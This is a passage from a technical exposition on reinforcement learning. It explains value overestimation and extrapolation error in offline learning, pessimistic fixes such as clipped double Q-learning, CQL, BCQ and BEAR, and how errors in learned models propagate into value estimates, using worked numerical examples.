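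$$\hat Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{critic}})$$

The outer inequalities hold because each gradient points in the direction that increases its own function fastest. The middle one holds if we assume that the critic does not underestimate π_true on average. The critic must then overestimate the policy that the actor adopts.

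### Actions without data

Selection bias arises even when the data cover every action equally well. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes a different problem, extrapolation error, in which the critic gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data. These errors can be positive or negative, and more data of the same kind may not reduce them. Choosing the highest estimate then favours the pairs whose error is positive.

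In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose every recorded episode starts in cell 1 and goes down. The critic's estimates are correct for going down from cells 2 and 3. It estimates 1.2 instead of the correct 0.729 for going up from cell 2, a move that never appears in the data. Its estimates for the other untried moves are low. Training on the fixed data then goes wrong in three steps.

1. The target queries an action without data. The recorded step from cell 1 to cell 2 has the target 0.9 × max(0.9, 1.2) = 1.08, although the correct value is 0.81.
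2. The policy moves towards the overestimated action. It now goes up from cell 2 and down from cell 1, so it alternates between the two cells forever and earns nothing.
3. No new data correct the estimate. A million more recordings of "down" would still contain no attempt to go up from cell 2.

Levine and colleagues make this argument for offline reinforcement learning in general. They add that the errors accumulate over training iterations and can make the final policy arbitrarily poor.

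The same mistake corrects itself if the agent can act, because the high estimate leads the agent to try moving up. With a learning rate of 1, its first move up from cell 2 lowers the estimate for that move from 1.2 to 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.97. Moving back down lowers the estimate for cell 1 to 0.87. A second move up lowers the estimate for moving up to 0.79, which is below the 0.9 for going down, so from then on the agent heads for the goal.

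Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe the accumulation with an inequality. Let ζ_k be the absolute difference between the critic and the optimal value function after k rounds of Q-learning, and let δ_k be the error that round k adds in fitting its targets. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

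Training keeps δ_k small only for recorded pairs, but the maximum runs over all actions.

### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested how much this matters by training DDPG for Hopper on data collected by another agent. The first experiment used all one million transitions from a DDPG agent that had explored with strong noise. In the second, two agents learned simultaneously from the same replay buffer, but only one of them chose the actions. The third used a million transitions from a trained expert.

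In all three experiments, the passive agent, which did not act, performed much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second experiment is the most informative because both agents had the same algorithm and data. The passive agent still did much worse in every trial, while the active agent's estimates remained stable, so poor data can't explain the difference. With the expert data, the passive agent soon switched to actions that the expert had never taken, because the critic overestimated them.

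Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained soft actor-critic on expert data for HalfCheetah. The returns were negative while the estimates were large and positive, and larger datasets did not help, as they should have if the problem were ordinary overfitting. An unmodified actor-critic method often did well on data from a random policy. Random data contain mistakes and cover the actions evenly, whereas expert data do not constrain the critic's estimates for actions the expert would not take.

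These experiments do not fully separate the effects of extrapolation from those of unstable bootstrapping, since both produce very large estimates in neural critics. The two probably reinforce each other.

Offline training can still work when the data are broad enough. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from camera images using about 500,000 recorded attempts. Further practice on the robots improved it considerably.

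### Choosing with one critic and evaluating with another

Double Q-learning addresses selection bias by training two critics. One chooses the next action and the other supplies its value:

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\,\hat Q_2\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}\hat Q_1(s',a')\right)$$

The second critic's target swaps the roles. If the critics' errors are independent, the first critic overestimating an action does not make the second more likely to overestimate it. The expected target is then the true value of the chosen action, which can be lower than the value of the best one. For example, let two actions be worth 1 and 0, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The maximum of a single critic's estimates is 1.20 on average. With two critics, the first chooses the worse action 24% of the time, so the average target is 0.76.

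Double DQN avoids the cost of a second critic by letting the current network choose and the target network evaluate:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat Q_{\theta^-}\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}\hat Q_\theta(s',a')\right)$$

The two networks share many errors, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the correction still depends on the quality of the targets. Even so, this split gave the lowest rate of soft divergence among the Atari agents that van Hasselt's team tested.

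Double DQN helps less in actor-critic agents, whose policies change slowly. In tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, its actor-critic version overestimated about as much as DDPG. Two separate critics, each with its own actor, did better but still overestimated. The critics learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates, so their errors were not independent.

### The minimum over several critics

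Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, takes the lower of the two estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma\min_{i=1,2}\hat Q_i\left(s',\pi(s')\right)$$

Both critics train on this target. It is part of TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and soft actor-critic commonly uses the same minimum.

If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum of two estimates is 0.56 too low on average, and the minimum of ten is 1.54 too low. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the maximum over ten actions is too high by the same 1.54. At γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.56 at every step would add up to about −56.

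In an agent that also selects actions, the two biases partly cancel. *Maxmin Q-learning* combines them explicitly for discrete actions:

$$y = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\min_{i=1,\dots,K}\hat Q_i(s',a')$$

The table gives the resulting bias in standard deviations, before discounting, if all errors are independent and all actions are equally good.

| Critics (K) | One available action | Ten available actions |
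|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.54 |
| 2 | −0.56 | +0.67 |
| 4 | −1.03 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −0.71 |

Using four critics happens to remove the bias when ten actions have equal value, but it leads to underestimation when there are fewer such actions. The right number of critics therefore depends on the task and can differ between states.

Averaging is a milder way to use an ensemble. According to *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), Averaged Q-learning is based on the observation that the variance of the errors in the targets controls the size of the bias. Averaging ten independent critics reduces the standard deviation of the error to about a third of a single critic's, so the bias from choosing the highest of ten action estimates falls from 1.54 to 0.49. Averaging never pushes the estimates below the true values, but it can't remove an error that all the critics share.

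Taking the minimum also steers the policy towards states with reliable estimates, because it lowers an estimate more where the critics differ more. This could help with extrapolation error too, provided that the critics differ on unfamiliar actions.

Ensemble members may not make independent errors. They usually have the same architecture and training data, and often the same targets, so they can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If ten critics have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.9, their minimum is on average only 0.49 standard deviations too low. If all ten also shared an overestimate of 5 standard deviations, their minimum would still be about 4.5 too high. In Park and colleagues' robot tests, ten critics performed almost the same as two, which also suggests diminishing returns.

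Giving each critic its own target can make the members more independent. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) compares two rules:

$$y_i = r+\gamma\hat Q_i(s',a') \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = r+\gamma\min_j\hat Q_j(s',a')\ \text{ for every critic}$$

With the first rule, the agent applies the minimum only when it updates the policy, so differences between the critics' predictions of later rewards can build up through bootstrapping. With the second, every critic fits the same number, which hides those differences. The paper shows that shared pessimistic targets, the more common choice, can raise the final estimates instead of lowering them. This can happen, for example, through generalisation. If a critic's features are 1 for a recorded pair and −1 for an unrecorded one, lowering the first estimate by 0.5 raises the second by 0.5.

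### Conservative Q-learning

Pessimism doesn't have to rely on differences between critics. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz already suggested training on artificial points with low values where data are sparse. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces CQL, which builds a similar idea into the critic's loss:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

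Here 𝒟 is the dataset, y is the usual bootstrapped target and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the estimates for actions that the current policy π prefers, and the second raises them for recorded actions. For a critic in the form of a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where β is the behaviour policy. Suppose β takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, while π takes each half the time. CQL raises the estimate for the common action by 0.44α and lowers that for the rare one by 4α. Averaged over π, the estimate falls by 1.78α. The average can never rise, whatever the two policies are, which is why CQL gives a lower bound on the policy's value in the absence of other errors. Individual actions can still be overestimated, as the common one is here.

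Under the same formula, CQL has the weakness of penalising good actions most when they are rare. A policy that always takes the good actions has a penalty of α if they make up 50% of the data in a state, and 9α if they make up 10%. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share grew, on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

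### Keeping the policy near the data

Policy constraints address extrapolation error at its source by limiting which actions the target may query. Batch-constrained Q-learning, the method that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup propose, allows only recorded actions in the maximum:

$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal D}\hat Q(s',a')$$

In the corridor, this excludes going up from cell 2, and the three estimates for going down are correct: 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They prove that, for deterministic environments with complete recorded episodes, the tabular method finds the best policy that stays within the data. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from every recorded state.

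Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so the deep version, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the target combines two critics:

$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a_i}\left[\lambda\min_{j=1,2}\hat Q_j(s',a_i)+(1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2}\hat Q_j(s',a_i)\right]$$

The parameter λ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. At λ = 0.75, two independent critics with unit-variance errors shift the estimate of a given action by −0.28 instead of −0.56. BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data in all the original experiments, and its estimates were stable.

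Kumar and colleagues object that resemblance to the behaviour policy is too strict a requirement. If that policy acts almost at random, a policy that has to resemble it also acts almost at random, even when the data are good enough to find the best action. Their method, BEAR, only requires the policy to choose actions that have a reasonable probability in the data. It updates the actor by

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\min_j\hat Q_j(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\left[\mathrm{MMD}\left(\mathcal D(s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]\le 0.05$$

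The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two sets of sampled actions. With only a few samples, it is roughly a test of whether the policy stays in the region the data cover.

BEAR outperformed BCQ by a wide margin on data from a partly trained policy, where BCQ often did little better than imitation. BEAR also worked on both expert and random data, whereas BCQ did well only on expert data and the unmodified actor-critic method did well only on random data. Replacing the minimum of the critics with their mean in the actor's update made no difference, which suggests that the constraint was responsible for most of the improvement. Performance sometimes declined in long runs, though, so some error apparently continued to accumulate.

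A constraint on actions only loosely limits the shift in states. According to Levine and colleagues, if the policy stays within a divergence of ε from the behaviour policy in every state, the divergence between the two policies' state distributions is at most a multiple of ε/(1 − γ)². When γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000.

### The cost of pessimism

A method that avoids overestimation can also miss good policies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VIPO* that offline methods without a learned model are often too conservative. Their method learns a model, penalises the model's uncertainty, and trains the model to agree with a value function learned directly from the data. The table averages their reported scores over three simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. TD3+BC adds an imitation penalty to TD3's actor.

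| Data | TD3+BC | CQL | VIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 7.5 | 14.0 | 32.0 |
| Partly trained policy | 74.0 | 62.8 | 93.6 |
| Replay buffer up to that policy | 33.3 | 69.5 | 95.1 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 105.3 | 100.3 | 113.6 |

All three methods do well when the data include expert actions. The gap is wider on the replay buffers, where TD3+BC has to stay close to many poor actions. VIPO's scores show that these datasets support better policies than the other two methods learned. But VIPO is also pessimistic and differs from the other two in several other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to excessive caution.

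In online learning, pessimism can also suppress the exploration that would correct the critic. Suppose an unfamiliar action is truly 1 better than a familiar one, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The minimum of two critics' estimates is still 0.44 above the familiar action's value on average, but the minimum of ten is 0.54 below it. An agent that always takes the highest-rated action would then tend to avoid the unfamiliar one and not collect the data needed to correct the underestimate, whereas it would try an action it overestimated.

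Fujimoto and colleagues reply that underestimation is far preferable, because the policy avoids underestimated actions and so does not spread their errors. This is convincing for actions the policy can avoid, but less so for the action it takes, whose lowered value enters every target. Taking the minimum also lowers uncertain estimates more than certain ones, so it can change the ranking of actions, which a uniform shift would not. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats underestimation in TD3 as a problem that needs its own correction. Hussing and colleagues' result on the hopping task, where a single critic outperformed the usual pair, is consistent with this concern.

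More recent evidence suggests that the best degree of optimism changes during training. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) added zero-mean noise to the value estimates inside the targets. Learning converged faster when the targets used the maximum over actions than when they used an average over the policy's actions, but it converged to values above the optimal ones. The paper's method therefore starts with the maximum and gradually moves to the average. This suits an online agent, which can correct early overestimates by acting on them, but an offline agent can't do this and so has more reason to accept values that are too low.

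## How model errors become value errors

Errors in a learned model carry over into the values an agent computes with it. The size of the value error depends on how often the model mispredicts the next state under the agent's policy, and on how much the predicted and real next states differ in value.

### The simulation lemma

Let P be the real transition probabilities, P̂ the model's, and V̂ the value function of policy π inside the model. Assume for simplicity that the model predicts rewards correctly. Now imagine a series of mixed runs. In run t, the policy acts in the real environment for t steps and in the model from then on. Run 0 takes place entirely in the model, so its expected return J₀ is V̂(s₀). As t grows, the expected return J_t approaches the true value V(s₀), because discounting shrinks the part that the model contributes. The value error is therefore a telescoping sum:

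$$\hat V(s_0)-V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(J_t-J_{t+1}\right)$$

Runs t and t + 1 agree up to state s_t. The next transition comes from the model in run t and from the environment in run t + 1, and both runs then continue in the model. The two returns differ only in the expected value of that next state, discounted by γ^{t+1}. Adding up all the differences gives

$$\hat V(s_0)-V(s_0)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V(s')\right]$$

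*Minimax Model Learning* (Voloshin, Jiang and Yue, 2021) uses the Bellman equation to derive the same identity. This identity is a special case of the residual identity, because γ times the bracket is the Bellman residual of V̂ in the real environment.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced to study exploration, turns this into a bound. Total variation is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. If it is at most δ for every state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bracket cannot exceed δ/(1 − γ), so

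$$|\hat V-V|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

As with residuals, training controls only the average error on the data. A density ratio can relate this to the average error over the states and actions the policy visits. Luo and colleagues describe another version of the bound, which uses the divergence between the target policy and the behaviour policy. For long horizons, this version is useful only if the two policies are nearly identical. At γ = 0.99, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of only 0.00001 adds 89 to the bound, although no value can exceed 100.

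### A missed 1% chance of failure

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but has a 1% chance at each step of failing permanently and earning nothing afterward. A model that omits this risk predicts a value of 100. The true value satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives about 50.25, so the prediction is about 49.75 too high.

The identity gives the same number. While the robot works, the expected next value is 100 under the model and 99 under the real probabilities. This difference of 1 applies for 50.25 discounted steps on average, and multiplying by γ gives 49.75. The simulation lemma bounds the error at 99, almost twice the actual error, because it counts the difference for all 100 discounted steps, although the model is accurate once the robot has failed.

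Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, remove this overcounting. They track the overlap between the state distributions in the model and in the environment. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ = 1%, at least 37% remains after 100 steps, whereas simply adding up the errors would leave nothing. With correct rewards, their bound is

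$$|\hat V-V|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The robot example reaches this bound exactly. Lobel and Parr use two similar environments to prove that the bound cannot be improved. The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99.

| Total variation error per step | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.75 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

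The original lemma is almost tight for very accurate models. The new bound stays below the largest possible value for less accurate ones, but it is still large. If the agent also uses the model to choose its policy, the possible loss doubles, so a 1% model error allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that improvements have to come from the model's training objective. This is true if only the model's total variation error is known, but a different measure of model error can also give better bounds.

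### Compounding in rollouts

A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input, so from the second step onwards the model's inputs are already slightly wrong. Total variation is a poor measure of such errors. Suppose an action moves a robot 1 m forwards or backwards with equal probability, and the model predicts 1.01 m instead. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so the total variation is 1, just as it would be if the model predicted 50 m.

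Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is 0.01 m. They combine it with the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. If the model's one-step error is at most Δ, the error after n steps is at most K times the previous error plus a new error of Δ. Repeating this gives

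$$\text{error}_n\;\le\;\Delta\left(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}\right)$$

With Δ = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is 0.10 for K = 0.9, 0.5 for K = 1 and 11.6 for K = 1.1. Errors therefore level off when the dynamics bring nearby states together, but can grow exponentially when the dynamics push those states apart.

If the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance and γK is below 1, the value error is at most

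$$\frac{\gamma K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$$

With γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.01 and K_R = 1, the bound on the value error is 2 for K = 0.5, 9.1 for K = 0.9 and 99 for K = 1. The formula gives no bound for K above about 1.01.

In both results, K can be the constant of the model or of the environment, whichever is smaller. Forcing the model to be smooth therefore improves the bound, but if the real dynamics are not smooth, Δ will increase.

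The constant K is set by the worst pair of states, so the bound can be far too pessimistic. Asadi and colleagues give a gridworld where K = 2 because an obstacle can stop the agent in one cell while an agent in the neighbouring cell moves on. Over ten steps, the bound on the error is then 1,023Δ, although most pairs of cells don't separate at all. The one-step constant can also mislead in a linear system. The matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has K ≈ 1.21, yet applying it repeatedly shrinks every difference toward zero.

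Their analysis of rollouts also assumes a fixed sequence of actions, but a policy chooses each action based on the state, so it takes a different action when the predicted state is wrong. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accounts for this with an additional factor that is larger when the policy's actions change more sharply with the state.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grow in practice. They used linear systems with three state variables and a common eigenvalue ρ, where disturbances die out if ρ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. They trained one-step models on 100 trajectories, then replayed the action sequences of separate test trajectories. In stable systems, the error quickly settled at a constant level. That level was much higher when ρ was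 close to 1, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. Across their experiments, the system's dynamics affected the errors more than the type of model did.

Some of the error in these systems was unavoidable because the effect of the actions changed randomly from one trajectory to the next. Setting the actions to zero made predictions about 100 times more accurate, but the shape of the error curves remained similar.

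A model can also predict several steps at once from the current state and a sequence of actions. This avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but as Luo and colleagues point out, the multi-step dynamics can be harder to learn, so the prediction may be less accurate.

### From state errors to value errors

An error in the predicted state matters only if it changes the value. Suppose the value of a robot's state changes by 50 per unit of tilt and does not depend on the colour of the floor. An error of 0.02 in tilt then changes the value by 1, while an error of 0.5 in colour does not affect it. But the squared error is 0.0004 for the tilt and 0.25 for the colour, so training to minimise squared error would put much more weight on the colour error.

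Small state errors can also have large effects where the value jumps. A legged robot that is about to fall may be in almost the same position as one that will recover, and the value function can be extremely steep between them.

### Jiang's explanation of the gap between theory and practice

Learned models have a reputation for accumulating errors, while theory suggests they should do at least as well as model-free methods. Jiang (2024) tries to reconcile the two in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. He describes the error in the simulation lemma as linear in the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while Luo and colleagues call it quadratic. The bounds depend on γ in the same way, but Jiang measures the error relative to the largest possible value, which itself grows with the horizon.

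In theory, fitting a stochastic model by maximum likelihood makes the KL divergence between the real transitions and the model small, which limits the total variation distance to at most √(KL/2). For example, a KL divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01. If the data cover the target policy, the simulation lemma then bounds the value error.

Jiang argues that deep reinforcement learning rarely works this way. Models often predict a single next state and are trained to minimise its squared distance to the real one. If such a prediction is even slightly off, its total variation error is 1 and the lemma is useless. The trouble would then come from the wrong kind of one-step error, not from accumulation. As evidence, Jiang cites Talvitie (2017), in which models of pixel images generated configurations that the real system could never produce.

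Squared error can still work if the model's value function is smooth. If V̂ changes by at most L per unit of distance and the environment is deterministic, the value error is at most γL/(1 − γ) times the average distance between predicted and real next states. Jiang's clearest example is linear control, where value functions are quadratic and squared error corresponds to maximum likelihood with Gaussian noise.

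His explanation has four premises, and they are not equally convincing.

- Theory favours models. This is reasonable for evaluating one policy that the data cover. When the agent chooses a policy by planning in the model, the data must also cover the chosen policy, and planning tends to select policies that the model overrates.
- Few deep methods fit stochastic models by maximum likelihood. This seems too strong, since Luo and colleagues list several that fit Gaussian models in this way. But Gaussian models do not rescue the theory. Many robot simulators are deterministic, and a Gaussian with any spread has a total variation of 1 from a single point.
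- Accumulation is not the main problem. Lambert and colleagues' results count against this, because state errors grew much more in some systems than in others. The two explanations also overlap mathematically. If each step stretches distances by at most K, the slope L is at most K_R/(1 − γK). Inserting this into Jiang's bound gives exactly the bound of Asadi and colleagues, so a large L already includes the growth of errors along a rollout.
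- Smooth values explain the successes. This is plausible for gentle movements and less so for tasks with falls or collisions. Jiang offers it as a possible explanation and does not test it. One advantage is that the condition concerns the learned model, which the agent can inspect, whereas it cannot inspect the real environment.

His main conclusion survives these objections. A low prediction loss guarantees accurate values only if the loss measures differences that matter for value.

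### Losses that take value into account

In the simulation lemma, the model appears only through the expected value of the next state. Value-aware model learning (VAML), which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains the model on this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V(s')\right)^2\right]$$

Since the right value function V is unknown at first, the original method minimises the loss for the worst V in a whole class, which is difficult with neural networks. A later version, IterVAML, uses the current critic as V instead.

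For that V, a model with zero loss produces the same Bellman update as the real environment. Grimm and colleagues call such models value-equivalent, and they need not be realistic. In the robot example with values of 100 and 0, if some damaged state is worth 99, a model could predict that state every time and still give the correct update. But the equivalence holds only for the value functions used to establish it. If the critic's estimate for that state later changes to 60, the same model gives a wrong update.

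Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more stable approximation called VaGraM. They approximate the critic by a straight line around each recorded next state s', which turns the value difference into the critic's gradient times the prediction error. Squaring this product directly would let errors cancel. With a gradient of (50, 10), errors of 1 and −5 contribute +50 and −50, so the loss would be zero despite a poor prediction. VaGraM instead squares each dimension's contribution separately:

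$$\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial V(s')}{\partial s'_j}\right)^2\left(\hat s'_j-s'_j\right)^2$$

The two contributions now total 5,000. In the earlier example, the tilt error has a loss of 1 and the colour error has a loss of 0.

In tests on the Hopper robot with MBPO, an agent that trains its critic on short model rollouts, VaGraM and maximum likelihood performed equally well when the model had the usual four layers of 200 units. With two layers of 64 units, the agent with the maximum-likelihood model could not keep the robot upright even briefly, while VaGraM lost almost no performance. VaGraM also did better when the observations included 15 irrelevant dimensions, but neither method consistently kept the robot upright with 20. Weighting by value seems most useful when the model is too small to predict everything.

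These losses still average over the recorded data. Voloshin and colleagues add a weight w(s, a) for the shift to the target policy's visits:

$$\min_{\hat P}\max_{w,V}\left|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[w(s,a)\left(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim\hat P}V(\tilde s)-V(s')\right)\right]\right|$$

Their guarantee requires suitable classes for w and V, and the method must search for the worst pair, much as the original VAML searches for the worst V.

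### A counterexample to the MuZero loss

To train its model, MuZero starts from a recorded state, replays the recorded actions in the model, and compares the predicted rewards and values with targets from the data. It does not compare predicted states with recorded ones. Jiang analyses a simplified version that compares only rewards, and shows that the true model does not always have the lowest loss.

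In his counterexample, an episode has two steps. The agent reaches state A or state C with equal probability, whatever its first action. In A, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0. In C, going left earns 0 and going right earns 1. The data come from random actions. The true model M* reproduces these transitions. A wrong model M always predicts a third state B, where both actions earn 0.5.

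| | True model M* | Wrong model M |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted second reward | 0 or 1, equally likely | always 0.5 |
| Expected squared error | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of "left in A, right in C" | 1 | 0.5 |

M* has the higher loss because it samples its second state independently of the one in the data, so its predicted reward is wrong half the time. M avoids this by predicting the average. M* would still have the higher loss with more data. If the agent could instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.75 at the start, planning in M would lead it to do so and lose 0.25.

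State B never occurs in the real environment, but Jiang notes that the result would still hold if B had a small real probability. The underlying problem is that the loss replays fixed actions, while a good policy chooses actions based on the state.

In deterministic environments, the loss identifies the right predictions given enough data, but enough can mean exponentially many episodes. Jiang constructs a model that is wrong about only one sequence of H actions, to which it assigns a return of 100 instead of 0. An episode of random actions contains that sequence with probability 2^−H, or about one in a million for H = 20, even though random data cover the real states and actions well. These are worst cases, and Jiang also cites later work that found the loss may be justified in a linear control setting.

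### Calibrated value-aware losses

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, traced the same bias through a whole family of losses. Let x̂_m be the model's state after m steps and x_m the recorded one. The loss compares the critic's estimate at x̂_m with a target from x_m that includes b recorded rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat V(\hat x_m)-\left(r_m+\dots+\gamma^{b-1}r_{m+b-1}+\gamma^b V(x_{m+b})\right)\right)^2\right]$$

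MuZero uses m and b of at least 1, IterVAML corresponds to b = 0, and m = 0 gives ordinary TD learning.

For m = 1 and b = 0, the expected loss with one sample from the model is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}V-\mathbb{E}_{P}V\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V)+\mathrm{Var}_{P}(V)$$

The middle term penalises a model for predicting varied outcomes, even when they are correct. In the robot example, with values of 100 and 0, a 1% chance of failure gives a variance of 99. The true model has a loss of 0 + 99 + 99 = 198, while a model that never predicts failure has a loss of 1 + 0 + 99 = 100. Among models that differ only in the probability of failure, the one that sets it to zero has the lowest loss. Averaging k model samples divides the middle term by k, but the true model has a lower loss than the model without failures only when k is at least 100.

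The correction, called CVAML, estimates the variance from two or more model samples and subtracts it. Getting these samples is much easier than solving the double-sampling problem in Bellman residual minimisation, because an agent can sample its own model any number of times. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is calibrated, meaning that minimising it does not select a wrong model when a correct one is available.

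MuZero trains its model and critic with the same loss, so correcting the loss for the model alone is not enough. Even a perfect model can sample a failed robot in an update where the recorded robot still works, and the critic then learns a high value for the failed state. Over many updates that start from a working robot, the working and failed states receive the same average target, 49.75, although their true values are 50.25 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend CVAML for the model and an ordinary TD loss for the critic.

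The bias does not arise with deterministic models, which most MuZero-style agents use. The 2025 paper also proves that a deterministic model can reproduce the expected next value in a random environment, under continuity conditions on the states, the transitions and the critic. The proof shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it.

In small random environments, CVAML reliably had the lowest value error except when the transitions were nearly deterministic. The results on seven simulated control tasks were more mixed. With stochastic models, calibration clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but had less effect on the dog tasks. Calibration also mattered less for IterVAML, whose loss trains only the model. Deterministic models with the IterVAML loss did best overall on the humanoid tasks, but stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though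 the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that random predictions make it harder for the critic to exploit the model's errors.

### When a wrong critic decides which errors matter

Value-aware losses depend on a critic that may be wrong. In Jiang's counterexample, a random policy collects the data, and a critic that correctly evaluates that policy gives A, B and C the same value, 0.5. A value-aware loss is then zero for the wrong model. With a critic for the best policy, A and C would be worth 1 and B 0.5, so the loss would be nonzero. But an agent that relies on the wrong model may not discover how good the best policy is.

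An error in the critic can also preserve itself. Suppose the true value changes by 50 per unit of tilt, but the critic's slope is zero. VaGraM then ignores errors in tilt, and a tilt prediction off by 0.5 can change the true value by 25. If the critic trains on rollouts in which the tilt is mostly wrong, the rewards may show little connection with the earlier tilt, so the critic's slope stays near zero. Training on real transitions can break this loop.

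Voelcker and colleagues showed in 2022 that the original value-aware losses have another weakness. These losses evaluate the critic at the predicted state, where it may never have been trained. For example, suppose the critic estimates a value of 10 for both the real next state and some unreachable state. Predicting either state then gives zero loss. If the critic's next update changes the estimates to 12 and 40, respectively, a target computed with the unreachable state is 28γ too high, and the model may not return to realistic predictions.

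On a pendulum task, a small neural network trained with VAML fitted the first critic but diverged when the critic changed, because its predictions had moved outside the states that the pendulum can reach. A linear model remained stable, as did VaGraM, which uses the critic's gradient only at recorded states. But those gradients can also be wrong. With 20 irrelevant dimensions, VaGraM failed too, because the critic had too little data to learn which dimensions mattered.

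Adding a loss that does not depend on the critic's estimates can help. In the 2025 experiments, the model also learned to predict the encoded next state. Without this loss, IterVAML was stable but achieved only trivial performance on the humanoid. The extra loss has its own bias in random environments, because a deterministic model learns to predict the average of the possible encoded next states. The critic's value for that average equals the average of its values for those states only if the critic is linear in the encoding.

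## Training a critic on imagined states

A model can predict the result of an action the agent never tried, so it can supply transitions missing from the critic's training data. But the critic has to estimate the value of the state where each simulated transition ends. If it has never trained on similar states, that estimate is arbitrary, and the update carries the error into the value estimate for the preceding state.

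### Hallucinated values

Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990, applies Q-learning to simulated transitions as well as real ones. In its original form, each planning update simulates a single step from a state the agent has visited. In a small deterministic environment, the model can be a table of recorded transitions, so every simulated next state is real, whereas a neural network can predict states that don't exist.

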